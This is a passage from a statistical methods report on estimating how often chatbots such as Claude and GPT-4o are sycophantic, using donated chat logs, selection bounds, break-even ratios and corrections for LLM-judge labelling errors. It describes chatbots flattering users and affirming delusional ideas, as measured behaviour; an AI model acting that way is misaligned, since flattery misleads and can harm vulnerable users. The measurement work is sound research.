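Bounds can also look narrower because researchers have left people out of the calculation. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, give an example from a long-running American survey that set out to interview 6,812 young people in 1979. Of these, 5,556 reported whether they had a job in 1991. The bounds on the employment rate for all 6,812 are 63.6% and 82.1%. Leaving out the 701 people who never gave a first interview narrows the bounds to 70.9% and 80.0%, but the result then describes only people willing to be interviewed at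 least once.

Advertising a study as data donation from the start, which *Can't get enough data?* tests, could have the same effect. People who dislike the idea may decline the invitation, which raises the donation rate among participants. The bounds for everyone invited might be no narrower.

### Limiting the share of conversations that can count

Outsiders can sometimes use a company's usage figures to set an upper bound on how common one kind of sycophancy is, without labelling any replies. Anthropic found that about 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance, so even if Claude had been sycophantic in every one, sycophantic guidance would make up only about 6% of all conversations. For sycophantic relationship guidance, the upper bound is about 0.7% of all conversations.

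Labelling some of the conversations narrows the range further. If researchers had labels for 21% of the guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 20% of those, the sycophancy rate among all guidance conversations would be between about 4.2% and 83%. Sycophantic guidance conversations would then make up between 0.25% and 5% of all conversations.

The range is narrow because the denominator now includes the other 94% of conversations. The researcher knows no more than before about how often Claude flatters people who ask for guidance. The 6% limit would apply to all sycophancy only if none occurred outside those conversations, which is hard to believe.

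The limit also depends on the accuracy of the published share. If Anthropic's classifier had missed a quarter of the guidance conversations and made no other errors, the true share and the limit would both be 8%.

### Assuming a direction

A researcher may assume that donors encountered sycophancy at least as often as everyone else. The unknown rate *q* then cannot exceed the sample rate *p*, so prevalence lies between *sp* and *p*. For the 1,131 Character.AI users, this assumption narrows the range from 4.2–83.2% to 4.2–20%. Assuming instead that donors encountered sycophancy at most as often as everyone else gives a range of 20–83.2%.

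Grouping by topic does help once we assume which way selection biases the rate. In the running example, assuming that donated conversations are at least as sycophantic as the rest gives an upper bound of 26.4%, the raw rate. Making that assumption within each topic lowers the bound to 16.1%, the post-stratified estimate. The true rate of 9% is below both.

But the evidence on the direction of selection is mixed. In the earlier variant of the running example, where embarrassment discouraged users from donating sycophantic conversations, the raw rate was 8.9% and the post-stratified estimate was 4.8%, both below the true 9%. A researcher who assumed the wrong direction would report one of these as the maximum. The raw rate is only slightly too low, but the post-stratified estimate is about half the true rate, and more donations of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

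Ordinary survey weights can also imply that non-respondents have a higher or lower rate than respondents, even if the researcher never stated this. In the American employment survey, 78.0% of respondents had a job, and Horowitz and Manski obtained 79.6% using the weights supplied with the data. That estimate is correct only if 86.7% of the non-respondents had jobs. But MaCurdy, Gritz and Mroz found that, in the same survey, people who later dropped out had been employed less often than those who stayed.

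Researchers can check an adjusted sycophancy rate in the same way, by solving the prevalence formula for *q*, the rate among non-donors. If weighting the 237 Character.AI donors gave an estimate of 25%, the rate among non-donors would have to be about 26%. An adjusted estimate below 4.2% or above 83.2% could not be correct.

A milder assumption about direction concerns a recorded variable instead of donation itself. For example, a researcher might assume that people who often argue with a chatbot encounter sycophancy at least as often as people who rarely do. Economists call such a variable a monotone instrument. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used such assumptions to bound poverty rates in ten European countries.

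Suppose the two groups are equally large. Among people who rarely argue, 60% donate and 20% of the donors have encountered sycophancy, so the group's rate is between 12% and 52%. Among people who often argue, 20% donate and 30% of the donors have encountered it, so the rate is between 6% and 86%. Under the assumption, the second group's rate must also be at least 12%. This narrows the overall range only slightly, from 9–69% to 12–69%, but the assumption is easier to defend.

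### Sampling error

The bounds for the 1,131 Character.AI users have no sampling error, because the researchers know exactly how many of them donated. Sampling error would matter if those users were a random sample of a larger population, because another sample would have produced slightly different bounds.

Sampling error is usually small compared with the distance between the bounds. In the employment example, Horowitz and Manski calculate 95% confidence intervals of 62.3–64.9% for the lower bound and 81.0–83.1% for the upper one. Each interval is less than 3 points wide, while the bounds are more than 18 points apart. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would narrow the intervals but not the gap between the bounds.

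A researcher could report an interval wide enough to contain both true bounds 95% of the time. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, propose a slightly narrower interval that contains the true prevalence 95% of the time. If the bounds are far apart, the true prevalence can be close to only one of them, so sampling error can make the interval miss it on only one side. The margin at each end can therefore be 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

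If the 1,131 people had been a random sample of all users, the standard errors would be about 0.6 percentage points for the lower bound and 1.1 for the upper. The Imbens–Manski interval would be 3.2–85.0%, slightly wider than the bounds of 4.2–83.2%.

The smaller margin fails when nearly everyone donates, because the two bounds are then so close together that the true rate can fall outside on either side. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier *c* that depends on the width:

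Φ(*c* + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−*c*) = 0.95

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. When the width is zero, *c* is 1.96, as for an ordinary confidence interval. It falls to about 1.68 when the width equals one standard error and approaches 1.645 as the width grows.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general version of this method relies on an assumption its inventors had not noticed, that estimates of the width of the bounds become unusually precise as the width approaches zero. He proposed an alternative for cases where this assumption fails. It holds for the missing data discussed here because the width is the share of people who did not donate, and a share close to zero has little sampling error.

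Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, combine both sources of error in one figure. They recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds with a total margin of error, which is the square root of the largest possible average squared error:

total margin of error = ½ × √(*s*²/*n* + (1 − *s*)²)

Here *n* is the number of respondents. The first term under the root shrinks as *n* grows, and the second does not.

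They apply this to a presidential poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 people and 1,532 took part. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The bounds on his support are 0.7% and 99.4%, and the total margin of error is about 49 points. The published margin of 2.8 points covers only sampling error.

For the Character.AI users, the midpoint is 43.7%, with a total margin of error of about 40 points. The midpoint minimizes the worst possible error, but it is not necessarily the most likely value, and few people would guess 43.7% after seeing a rate of 20% among donors. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies bounds to the post-stratification of opinion polls, stresses that such a range has no natural centre.

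### The objection that the bounds are uninformative

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* says that William Cochran used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they often gave very conservative results. He and two colleagues used them again in 1954 to examine Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, but Horowitz and Manski note that later researchers did not pursue the idea. *Bounding MrP* suggests that the same complaint may explain why political scientists seldom use bounds today.

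Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that bounds show the trade-off between the strength of the assumptions and the strength of the findings. He argues that journals and the public reward definite answers, which gives researchers an incentive to make assumptions they can't defend. He also expects wider agreement on results that need only weak assumptions. The Character.AI example shows how much each assumption contributes.

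| Assumption about the 894 non-donors | Prevalence among the 1,131 users |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% to 83.2% |
| They encountered sycophancy no more often than donors | 4.2% to 20% |
| They encountered it no less often than donors | 20% to 83.2% |
| They encountered it exactly as often as donors | 20% |

A reader who rejects the last assumption can still use the bounds that don't depend on it. Assuming a limit on the selection ratio would give a range between those in the first and last rows. As *Bounding MrP* acknowledges, the bounds don't help anyone choose between the rows, so researchers still need evidence about why people donate conversations.

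Manski's reply is less helpful for public collections. A range from 0.03% to 99.93% does show that any single estimate comes almost entirely from assumptions. But the range would be nearly the same for any chatbot and any behaviour, so it can't show whether one chatbot is more sycophantic than another.

In a closed frame, one end of the range can be informative even when the range is wide. Zhang and colleagues found at least one companionship-oriented conversation in the chats of 92.9% of donors. If the labels are right, at least 19% of the 1,131 people surveyed had had such a conversation, whatever the non-donors' chats contain. Only 11.8% had named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, so the survey answer alone would have understated how many people had such conversations.

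## Bounds when the strength of selection is limited

Researchers who doubt that donated conversations resemble the rest may still be willing to assume that no conversation in the target population was more than γ (gamma) times as likely to enter the sample as any other. If γ is 1, the sycophancy rate in the sample needs no correction. As γ grows, the range of possible rates widens towards the worst-case bounds.

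### Aronow and Lee's bounds

Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, showed how to calculate this range by finding the smallest and largest values that the inverse-propensity-weighted estimate could take across all permitted sets of weights. Their example was a sample of needles from a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

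Suppose 20 of 100 donated conversations are sycophantic and γ is 2. Only the relative weights matter, so they can run from 1 to 2. The lowest estimate comes from giving the sycophantic conversations a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 2, which makes the rate 20/(20 + 160), or 11.1%. Swapping the weights gives the highest estimate, 40/(40 + 80), or 33.3%. For a sample rate of *p*, the formulas are

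lowest rate = *p* / (*p* + γ(1 − *p*))

highest rate = γ*p* / (γ*p* + 1 − *p*)

No other weights could give a more extreme result, because raising the weight of a sycophantic conversation raises the estimate and raising the weight of any other conversation lowers it. The estimate is therefore highest when all the sycophantic conversations have the largest allowed weight and all the rest have the smallest, and lowest when these weights are swapped. Either extreme would mean that users chose which conversations to donate based only on whether they were sycophantic, and as strongly as γ allows. The selection-odds formula gives the same two results with selection ratios of γ and 1/γ.

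The bounds on a proportion hold as long as the average inclusion probabilities of sycophantic and other conversations differ by a factor of at most γ, even if some pairs of conversations differ by more.

### The limit applied within topics

A researcher can apply the formulas to each topic's sample rate and average the results by population share. In the running example, with γ at 2, the range is 25.0% to 57.1% for relationships and 6.8% to 22.7% for other guidance. Weighting these ranges by the population shares of 12% and 88% gives an overall range of 9.0% to 26.8%, compared with the single estimate of 16.1% from matching the share of relationship conversations.

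| γ within each topic | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Reaches the true 9.0%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% | No |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 21.9% | No |
| 2 | 9.0% | 26.8% | Just |
| 3 | 6.3% | 34.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 3.9% | 46.5% | Yes |

The range for γ = 2 ends at the true rate because donors in the example favoured sycophantic conversations by exactly that factor. A researcher who considered 1.5 a generous limit would report 11.5% to 21.9%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is only as reliable as the choice of γ, and that choice cannot be based on the donated conversations, because the same 1,000 conversations could have come from a population with any of these selection ratios.

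Grouping by topic narrows these bounds, although it did not narrow the worst-case bounds. Without grouping, γ would also have to cover the donors' preference for relationship conversations, which raises the overall selection ratio to about 3.6. The range would then run from 9% to about 56%.

The researcher doesn't need to know whether selection raises or lowers the estimate to use this method. In the variant where embarrassment made donors half as likely to release sycophantic conversations, the matched estimate was 4.8%. With γ at 2, the range is 2.5% to 9.0%, and its upper end again just reaches the true rate.

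### Scores and shape constraints

If a judge gives each conversation a score instead of a yes or no, the highest and lowest possible averages come from giving the larger weight to every score on one side of a threshold. Suppose five conversations score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and γ is 3. Their unweighted average is 4. Tripling the weight of the 9 alone gives 5.4, but tripling the 5 as well lowers it to 5.3, so 5.4 is the maximum. The lowest average, 2.9, comes from tripling the weights of the 1 and the 2. A computer can find both limits by sorting the scores and trying each possible threshold.

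These extreme weights imply an odd population, in which conversations just above the threshold are much more or less common, relative to the sample, than those just below it. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows the bounds by excluding populations with an implausible shape. For example, the method can require the distribution to be symmetric or log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak and tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential curve.

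Requiring the distribution to be symmetric or log-concave doesn't help with a yes/no label. Symmetry would force the rate to be exactly 50%, and every yes/no distribution is log-concave, so requiring log-concavity rules nothing out. Either requirement could help with scores, but the researcher would have to justify assuming that shape. For example, if most conversations get the lowest score and a small group of very flattering ones scores near the top, the distribution isn't log-concave because it has two peaks.

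### Response rates, population shares and known directions

In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020) criticise Aronow and Lee's method for covering only averages, having no procedure for sampling error, often giving implausibly wide ranges, and ignoring what researchers know about the population. They instead search only among weights that agree with the known facts. Another version of their paper, *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019), presents the search as an optimisation problem whose answers are the smallest and largest values that the constraints allow.

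Knowing the response rate can narrow the bounds. In the Character.AI study, 237 of 1,131 people donated chats, and the earlier example supposed that 47 of them had encountered sycophancy. If everyone's chance of donating was between 10% and 50%, γ is 5, and Aronow and Lee's formulas give a range of 4.7% to 55.3%. With the response rate, the range is narrower. The 47 donors would represent 94 people if each had a 50% chance of donating and 470 if each had a 10% chance, which is 8.3% to 41.6% of the 1,131 people.

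The response rate narrows the range here because the researcher has limited the probabilities themselves. If the researcher limits only their ratio, they can usually scale all the probabilities to match any response rate without changing the range.

Known population shares can narrow the range much more. In the running example, sycophantic relationship conversations were about 12.5 times as likely to enter the sample as frank conversations on other topics. Suppose the researcher assumes that no conversation was more than 13 times as likely to enter the sample as any other. The sycophancy rate could then be anywhere from 2.7% to 82.3% if the researcher ignores topic, but from 4.1% to 24.8% if the weights must give relationship conversations their true 12% share. Much of the first range requires weights that make relationship conversations far too common or too rare.

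The researcher may also know the direction of selection. If sycophantic conversations are at least as likely to enter the sample as others on the same topic, the range for γ = 2 shrinks from 9.0–26.8% to 9.0–16.1%.

Tudball and colleagues tested these constraints on UK Biobank, a volunteer health study. They estimated how staying in school until 16 affected the chance of earning more than £31,000 a year, using a 1972 English reform that raised the school leaving age. The unweighted estimate was an increase of 18.3 percentage points. Allowing some people to be 100 times as likely to take part as others gave a range from −151 to +269 points, although an effect on a probability can't exceed 100 points in either direction. They then added as constraints the study's 5.5% response rate, the share of men in the population, and the assumptions that women and people with more education, income or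 exercise were more likely to take part. This narrowed the range to between 17.6 and 27.0 points.

Even with the narrower range, the 95% confidence interval was 0.3 to 45.6 points, so the answer was still imprecise. The range also relied on a logistic model in which participation depended on sex, education, income and exercise, and it could be wrong if something unrecorded also influenced participation. For chat logs, a model of this kind would have to include sycophancy itself, because the concern is that sycophancy affects which conversations are included.

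Their procedure for sampling error also applies here without changes. If the 1,000 donated conversations in the running example are independent, the 95% interval around the γ = 2 range is 7.5% to 30.9%. For γ = 1.5 it is 9.6% to 25.3%, which still does not include the true rate.

### Indices of non-ignorable bias

*Indices of Non-ignorable Selection Bias for Proportions Estimated from Non-probability Samples* (Andridge and colleagues, 2019) replaces γ with a number φ (phi) between 0 and 1. The researcher combines the recorded variables into a proxy, a score that predicts the outcome as well as possible. When φ is 0, selection depends on the outcome only through the proxy and is ignorable. When φ is 1, selection depends entirely on a hidden continuous version of the outcome, which for chat logs could be how flattering the conversation was. The researcher then compares the estimates for φ values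 of 0, 0.5 and 1.

If the proxy is equally spread out in the donated and remaining conversations, the model gives

rate among the remaining conversations = Φ(*z* − *gd*)

*g* = (φ + (1 − φ)ρ) / (φρ + 1 − φ)

Φ is the normal probability function used earlier, *z* is the value at which Φ equals the sample rate, and *d* is how many standard deviations higher the proxy is among donated conversations. Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the hidden outcome in the sample, not Meng's data defect correlation.

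Suppose the sample rate is 26.4% and *d* is 0.5. With a weak proxy (ρ = 0.4), the estimates are 20% for φ = 0, 13% for φ = 0.5 and 3% for φ = 1. With a good proxy (ρ = 0.8), they are 15%, 13% and 10%. Recording variables that predict sycophancy therefore narrows the range of estimates. In addition, φ has a fixed maximum, whereas γ can be any number above 1.

However, the method assumes that selection on the outcome works in the same direction as selection on the proxy. If donors donate relationship conversations more often than other kinds but hold back the embarrassing ones, the model will lower an estimate that is already too low. And if the donated conversations match the population on the proxy, *d* is zero and the estimated bias is zero for every φ, however strongly donors favour conversations that contain flattery.

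### Choosing γ from recorded variables

Researchers often argue that an unrecorded influence is unlikely to be stronger than the strongest recorded one. They can therefore measure, as a ratio, how much a recorded trait affects inclusion and use that ratio as γ. The ratios vary widely, as these comparisons from sources described earlier and from a Spanish survey show.

| Trait | Comparison | Selection ratio |
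|---|---|---|
| Single rather than partnered | Donors and non-donors in the Character.AI study | 1.5 |
| Higher education | Spanish volunteers and a random sample | 4 |
| Asking for a task rather than for information | Australian WildChat and ChatGPT worldwide | 5.7 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18 to 29 | Spanish volunteers and a random sample | 12 |
| Message flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | WildChat and ShareGPT | 40 |

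Some of these ratios also reflect differences between products, countries and dates. Even so, a researcher could use the table to defend a γ of 2 or a γ of 10.

The argument can also lead to a limit that is too high or too low. In the running example, relationship conversations were 7.3 times as likely to enter the sample as others. Using 7.3 as the limit within topics gives a safe but very wide range of 2.7% to 55.6%, when a limit of 2 would have been enough. But suppose donors ignored topic and were still twice as likely to release sycophantic conversations. The recorded ratio would be 1, the sample rate would be 16.5%, and a researcher who set γ to 1 would report 16.5% with no allowance for selection.

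The Spanish survey shows how hard it is to measure selection on the outcome. Liu and colleagues compared 584 people recruited through online advertisements in January 2021 with 881 people reached by text messages to random mobile numbers, to find out whether people in a good mood were more likely to take part. Their method requires a variable that is related to the outcome but has no effect of its own on participation, and they chose people's ratings of their own health.

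People in a good mood were an estimated 1.7 times as likely to take part, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7.2. Among the volunteers, 43.9% reported a good mood. The adjusted population estimates were around 30%, with standard errors of about 14 percentage points for the two simplest methods. A chat study with the same uncertainty about its selection ratio would need a γ of 7.2 to cover the interval. In the running example, that γ gives a range of about 3% to 55%.

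### Choosing γ from donor studies

A panel survey that includes non-donors offers more direct evidence. Researchers could ask everyone how often their chatbot flatters them, then compare donation rates between people who report flattery and people who don't.

This will understate the ratio if people often fail to notice flattery. Suppose half the panel has encountered sycophancy, and 40% of these people donate compared with 20% of the others, so the true ratio is 2. If 70% of those who encountered it report it, and 30% of the others report it mistakenly, then 34% of those who report it donate, compared with 26% of those who don't, and the apparent ratio is 1.3. With a γ of 1.3, the true rate would fall far outside the running example's range.

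Researchers can avoid relying on users' impressions by comparing donors' shared conversations with their complete histories, as suggested earlier for Karnam and colleagues' collection. If the sycophancy rate is 9% across complete histories and 33 of 200 shared conversations (16.5%) are sycophantic, the selection ratio for sharing is 2, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.9 assuming the conversations are independent. Setting γ to the upper limit of 2.9 would be more prudent than setting it to 2.

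The result would apply only to donors' decisions about what to share. People who refuse to donate may decide differently, and they may also have different chats. If sycophantic conversations are 1.5 times as likely as other conversations to belong to people who share anything, the combined ratio is 3, above the study's upper limit.

### Choosing γ from a platform's random sample

A company's random sample gives the best measurement of the selection ratio, provided it covers the same product and period as the self-selected sample and the same judge labels both. The ratio is then the odds of sycophancy in the self-selected sample divided by the odds in the random sample. In the running example, an outsider could compare Anthropic's 25% for relationship conversations with the 40% among donated ones and obtain the correct ratio of 2.

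With real data, this comparison would also reflect differences between the two judges. If the outsider's judge finds every sycophantic conversation but also flags 5% of frank ones, a sample with a true rate of 16.5% would appear to have a rate of 20.7%. Comparing that with a published rate of 9% would give a selection ratio of 2.6 instead of 2, even if the company's own labels were perfect.

Once a company has published the rate, outsiders no longer need γ to estimate it for that product and period. Researchers can still use the measured ratio for later months, or for a product whose owner publishes nothing, if they assume that sharing habits are similar. Measuring the ratio in several periods would show how stable it is. Anthropic has both random samples and conversations that users rated, so it could publish this ratio for its feedback buttons without releasing any text.

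### The break-even selection ratio

A researcher who cannot defend any value of γ can turn the question round and calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion:

break-even ratio = odds of sycophancy in the sample / odds at the rate in question

Suppose a researcher wants to claim from the running example that more than 10% of guidance conversations are sycophantic. The sample odds are 264 to 736, or 0.359, and a rate of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives a break-even ratio of 3.2. The claim holds unless sycophantic conversations were at least 3.2 times as likely to enter the sample as the others.

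The 3.2 overstates the margin because it includes selection by topic, which the researcher already knows is strong. After matching on topic, a selection ratio of only 1.8 within each topic would bring the rate down to 10%. In the example that ratio was 2, so the claim is false. Researchers should therefore report the break-even ratio after adjusting for everything they can.

Comparisons between chatbots have a break-even ratio too. If 20% of chatbot A's shared conversations are sycophantic and 10% of chatbot B's are, the odds differ by a factor of 2.25. The true rates could be equal if the selection ratio for A's users were 2.25 times the ratio for B's. Ratios of 1.5 for A and 1/1.5 for B would be enough, so modest selection in opposite directions could account for a doubled rate.

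A break-even ratio is easier to report than a bound because the researcher doesn't have to choose γ first. But the reader still has to judge whether a ratio of 1.8 is plausible, which takes the same evidence as choosing γ.

### Logs from people who reported harm

Few collections contain as much sycophancy as the one in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found the participants through a survey that asked for volunteers, journalists, and the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by AI. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

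The paper's introduction puts sycophancy at more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but the caption of the chart it refers to gives more than 70%. The chart averages the participants' individual rates, so the higher figure may come from pooling all the messages. Pooling would give more weight to heavy users, one of whom supplied 31% of the messages.

Anthropic's 9% corresponds to odds of 0.099. Rates of 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 2.33 and 4, so the break-even ratios are about 24 and 40. Ratios this high would be hard to believe in an ordinary donation study, but they are unsurprising here because the researchers sought people whom chatbots had harmed and kept only the logs with signs of delusion.

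The calculation also compares rates that measure different things. Anthropic counted conversations, while Moore and colleagues counted messages. Half of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' data had at least 14 messages, about seven of them from the chatbot. If each of seven replies independently had a 70% chance of being sycophantic, 99.98% of conversations with seven replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply. The break-even ratio for conversations would then be about 46,000. The chatbots also differed. Anthropic studied Claude, while 81% of Moore and colleagues' messages for which the model was known came from chats with GPT-4o.

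The definitions of sycophancy differ most. Moore and colleagues count a message as sycophantic if it shows any of several behaviours, including summarising what the user said to show understanding, which a frank adviser might also do.

| Behaviour | Average share of chatbot messages | Ratio needed to match 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming or encouraging the user | 65% | 19 |
| Attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 6 |
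| Summarising what the user said | 36.3% | 6 |
| Saying that others admire the user | 3.6% | 0.4 |
| Dismissing evidence against the user's view | 2.7% | 0.3 |

Attributing grand significance comes closest to excessive praise, but its label is among the least reliable. In a check of 20 messages, the language model applied this label to 13, and most of the human readers agreed with the label for only four of those. If the same proportion held throughout, the rate would fall from 37.5% to about 12% and the break-even ratio from 6 to 1.3. That correction is based on very few messages, and the researchers thought the human majority was wrong about at least one of them.

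## Errors in labelling responses as sycophantic

All these estimates rely on a judge's labels, some of which will be wrong. The running example assumed perfect labels. Weighting and selection bounds can't remove labelling errors, which distort estimates from a random sample as much as those from a donated one.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

A judge's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is *p*, then

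measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the correct flags and the second the false positives. Solving for *p* gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

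Suppose a judge flags 9% of conversations, as Anthropic's did in its guidance study. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.04/0.75, or 5.3%. If the specificity is 0.99 instead, the true rate nearly doubles to 0.08/0.79, or 10.1%.

Specificity matters so much because most conversations are not sycophantic, which gives the judge many more chances to produce a false positive than a false negative.

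| True rate | Measured rate, specificity 0.95 | Measured rate, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 9% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 32.6% |

Sensitivity is 0.80 throughout. At a true rate of 1% and a specificity of 0.95, about six in seven flagged responses are not sycophantic. False positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 20% in the middle column. The judge overestimates the rate of sycophancy when the true rate is below that point and underestimates it when the true rate is above.

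False positives also make subjects look more alike than they are. If Anthropic's grader had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on every subject, correcting for its errors would raise the rate for relationships from 25% to 26.7% and lower the rate for other guidance from 6.8% to 2.4%. Relationship conversations would then be 11 times as likely to contain sycophancy as the rest, rather than about four.

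Published corrections for labelling errors vary in size. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), the model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents in British police logs, and the correction lowered this to 22.9%. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, the correction only raised the rate from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the measured rate was close to the point where false positives and false negatives cancel.

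A low measured rate is reassuring only if the judge has good sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 that reported no defects in one set of an AI agent's conversations. That sensitivity was for types of defect, while the reported rate was for conversation turns, so the paper presents its corrections as rough illustrations.

For sycophancy, the same mismatch arises when researchers check a judge on single replies but report a rate for conversations. If a judge has a specificity of 0.99 for single replies and makes its errors independently, it will flag at least one reply in 9.6% of ten-reply conversations with no sycophancy. A measured rate of 9% could then consist entirely of false positives.

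### Checking the judge against human labels

Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some conversations that the judge has also labelled, so these estimates have sampling error too. The measured 9% has almost no sampling error because it comes from Anthropic's 37,657 guidance conversations. But if people checked the judge on only 100 sycophantic and 100 frank conversations and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, Lee and colleagues' variance formula would give a 95% interval of about 0% to 11% around the corrected 5.3%.

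Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. Checking 1,000 frank conversations instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 3.5% and 7.2%. For these error rates, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human labels gives about five frank conversations for each sycophantic one.

Researchers often check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, which makes sensitivity and specificity misleading if they are calculated from the combined counts. In the example, people would confirm about 47 of 100 flagged conversations and find about one missed case among 100 unflagged ones. The combined counts give a sensitivity of 47/48, or 98%, and a specificity of 99/152, or 65%, both badly wrong. The researcher has to weight the two groups by their real shares of all conversations, 9% and 91%. The same weights give the prevalence, 0.09 × 47% + 0.91 × 1%, or about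 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = judge's rate in the large set + (human rate − judge's rate in the human-labelled set)

Suppose the judge flags 9.0% of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. People label a random sample of 500 of these and find sycophancy in 5.4%, while the judge flagged 9.2% of the same 500. The estimate is 9.0 + (5.4 − 9.2), or 5.2%. This is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, with the judge in place of the model of sycophancy.

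A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the human rate using the machine labels, relying on them only as much as their quality justifies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the estimate as the human rate plus λ times the judge's rate in the large set minus its rate in the human-labelled set, with the subtraction done first. Here the best λ is about 0.46, so the estimate is 5.4 + 0.46 × (9.0 − 9.2), or 5.3%.

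The next table compares the precision of these methods when the true rate is 5.3%, the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95.

| Method | 500 random human labels are worth | What must hold for the human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 500 | Same sycophancy rate as the target population |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 265 | Same sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 445 | Same average gap between human and machine labels |
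| PPI++ | about 765 | A random sample of the target population |

With a judge this inaccurate, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, the model-comparison site, where human labels alone would have been more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for all seven judges they examined.

Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan–Gladen can use human labels from a set whose sycophancy rate differs from that of ordinary traffic. Suppose people label donated conversations, 40% of which are sycophantic, and the judge is exactly as accurate on these as on ordinary traffic. It will flag 35% of them, 5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the 9% it flags in ordinary traffic and report 14%. Rogan–Gladen would give 5.3%, which is the true rate.

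### Human labels from released conversations

The choice of method matters because people can usually read only the conversations that users agreed to release. For example, Anthropic's staff checked its grader on conversations submitted through the feedback button. The company's post gives no error rates from this check, and any such rates would measure the grader's accuracy only on feedback conversations. Using them in the Rogan–Gladen correction would require assuming that the grader has the same accuracy on everyone else's conversations.

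The grader's error rates on feedback conversations may not hold for all conversations. Users may send in mostly blatant flattery, which is easier to spot. If the grader catches 90% of blatant cases and 60% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 84% when four in five cases are blatant, but 72% when two in five are. Differences in specificity would distort the estimate more. If specificity were 0.97 on feedback conversations but 0.95 overall, the correction would turn the measured 9% into 7.8%, when the lower specificity would give 5.3%. Self-selection would then have biased the correction, and no one could detect this from the checked conversations.

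*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar gap. It corrects for the errors of a classifier that detects whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured the classifier's error rates on pairs that included an AI reviewer, then applied them to pairs of human reviewers. This assumes the rates are the same for both kinds of pair, which the researchers call plausible but untested.

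*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the validation set from the same random sample used for the estimate and giving it the same weights. A chatbot company could approximate this by asking a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation, although some would refuse.

Outside researchers with donated conversations can follow part of this advice by having people label a random subset, which gives error rates that apply to the whole donated sample. The corrected rate still describes only the donated conversations, so the researchers then have to account for selection.

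Borrowing error rates measured on another chatbot's responses is also risky. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's biology tests, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the weaker one first.

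The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the quality measure, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. Suppose two chatbots are both sycophantic in 10% of conversations. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second writes more warmly. The measured rates are then 12.5% and 17%. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates gives 10% and 16%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 percentage points to 6.

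### Correcting labels before reweighting

Judges may also be less accurate on some topics than on others. In the running example, suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.90 for relationships, where it mislabels some sympathy as flattery, and 0.98 for other guidance. It would then flag 38% of the donated relationship conversations and 12.0% of the others.

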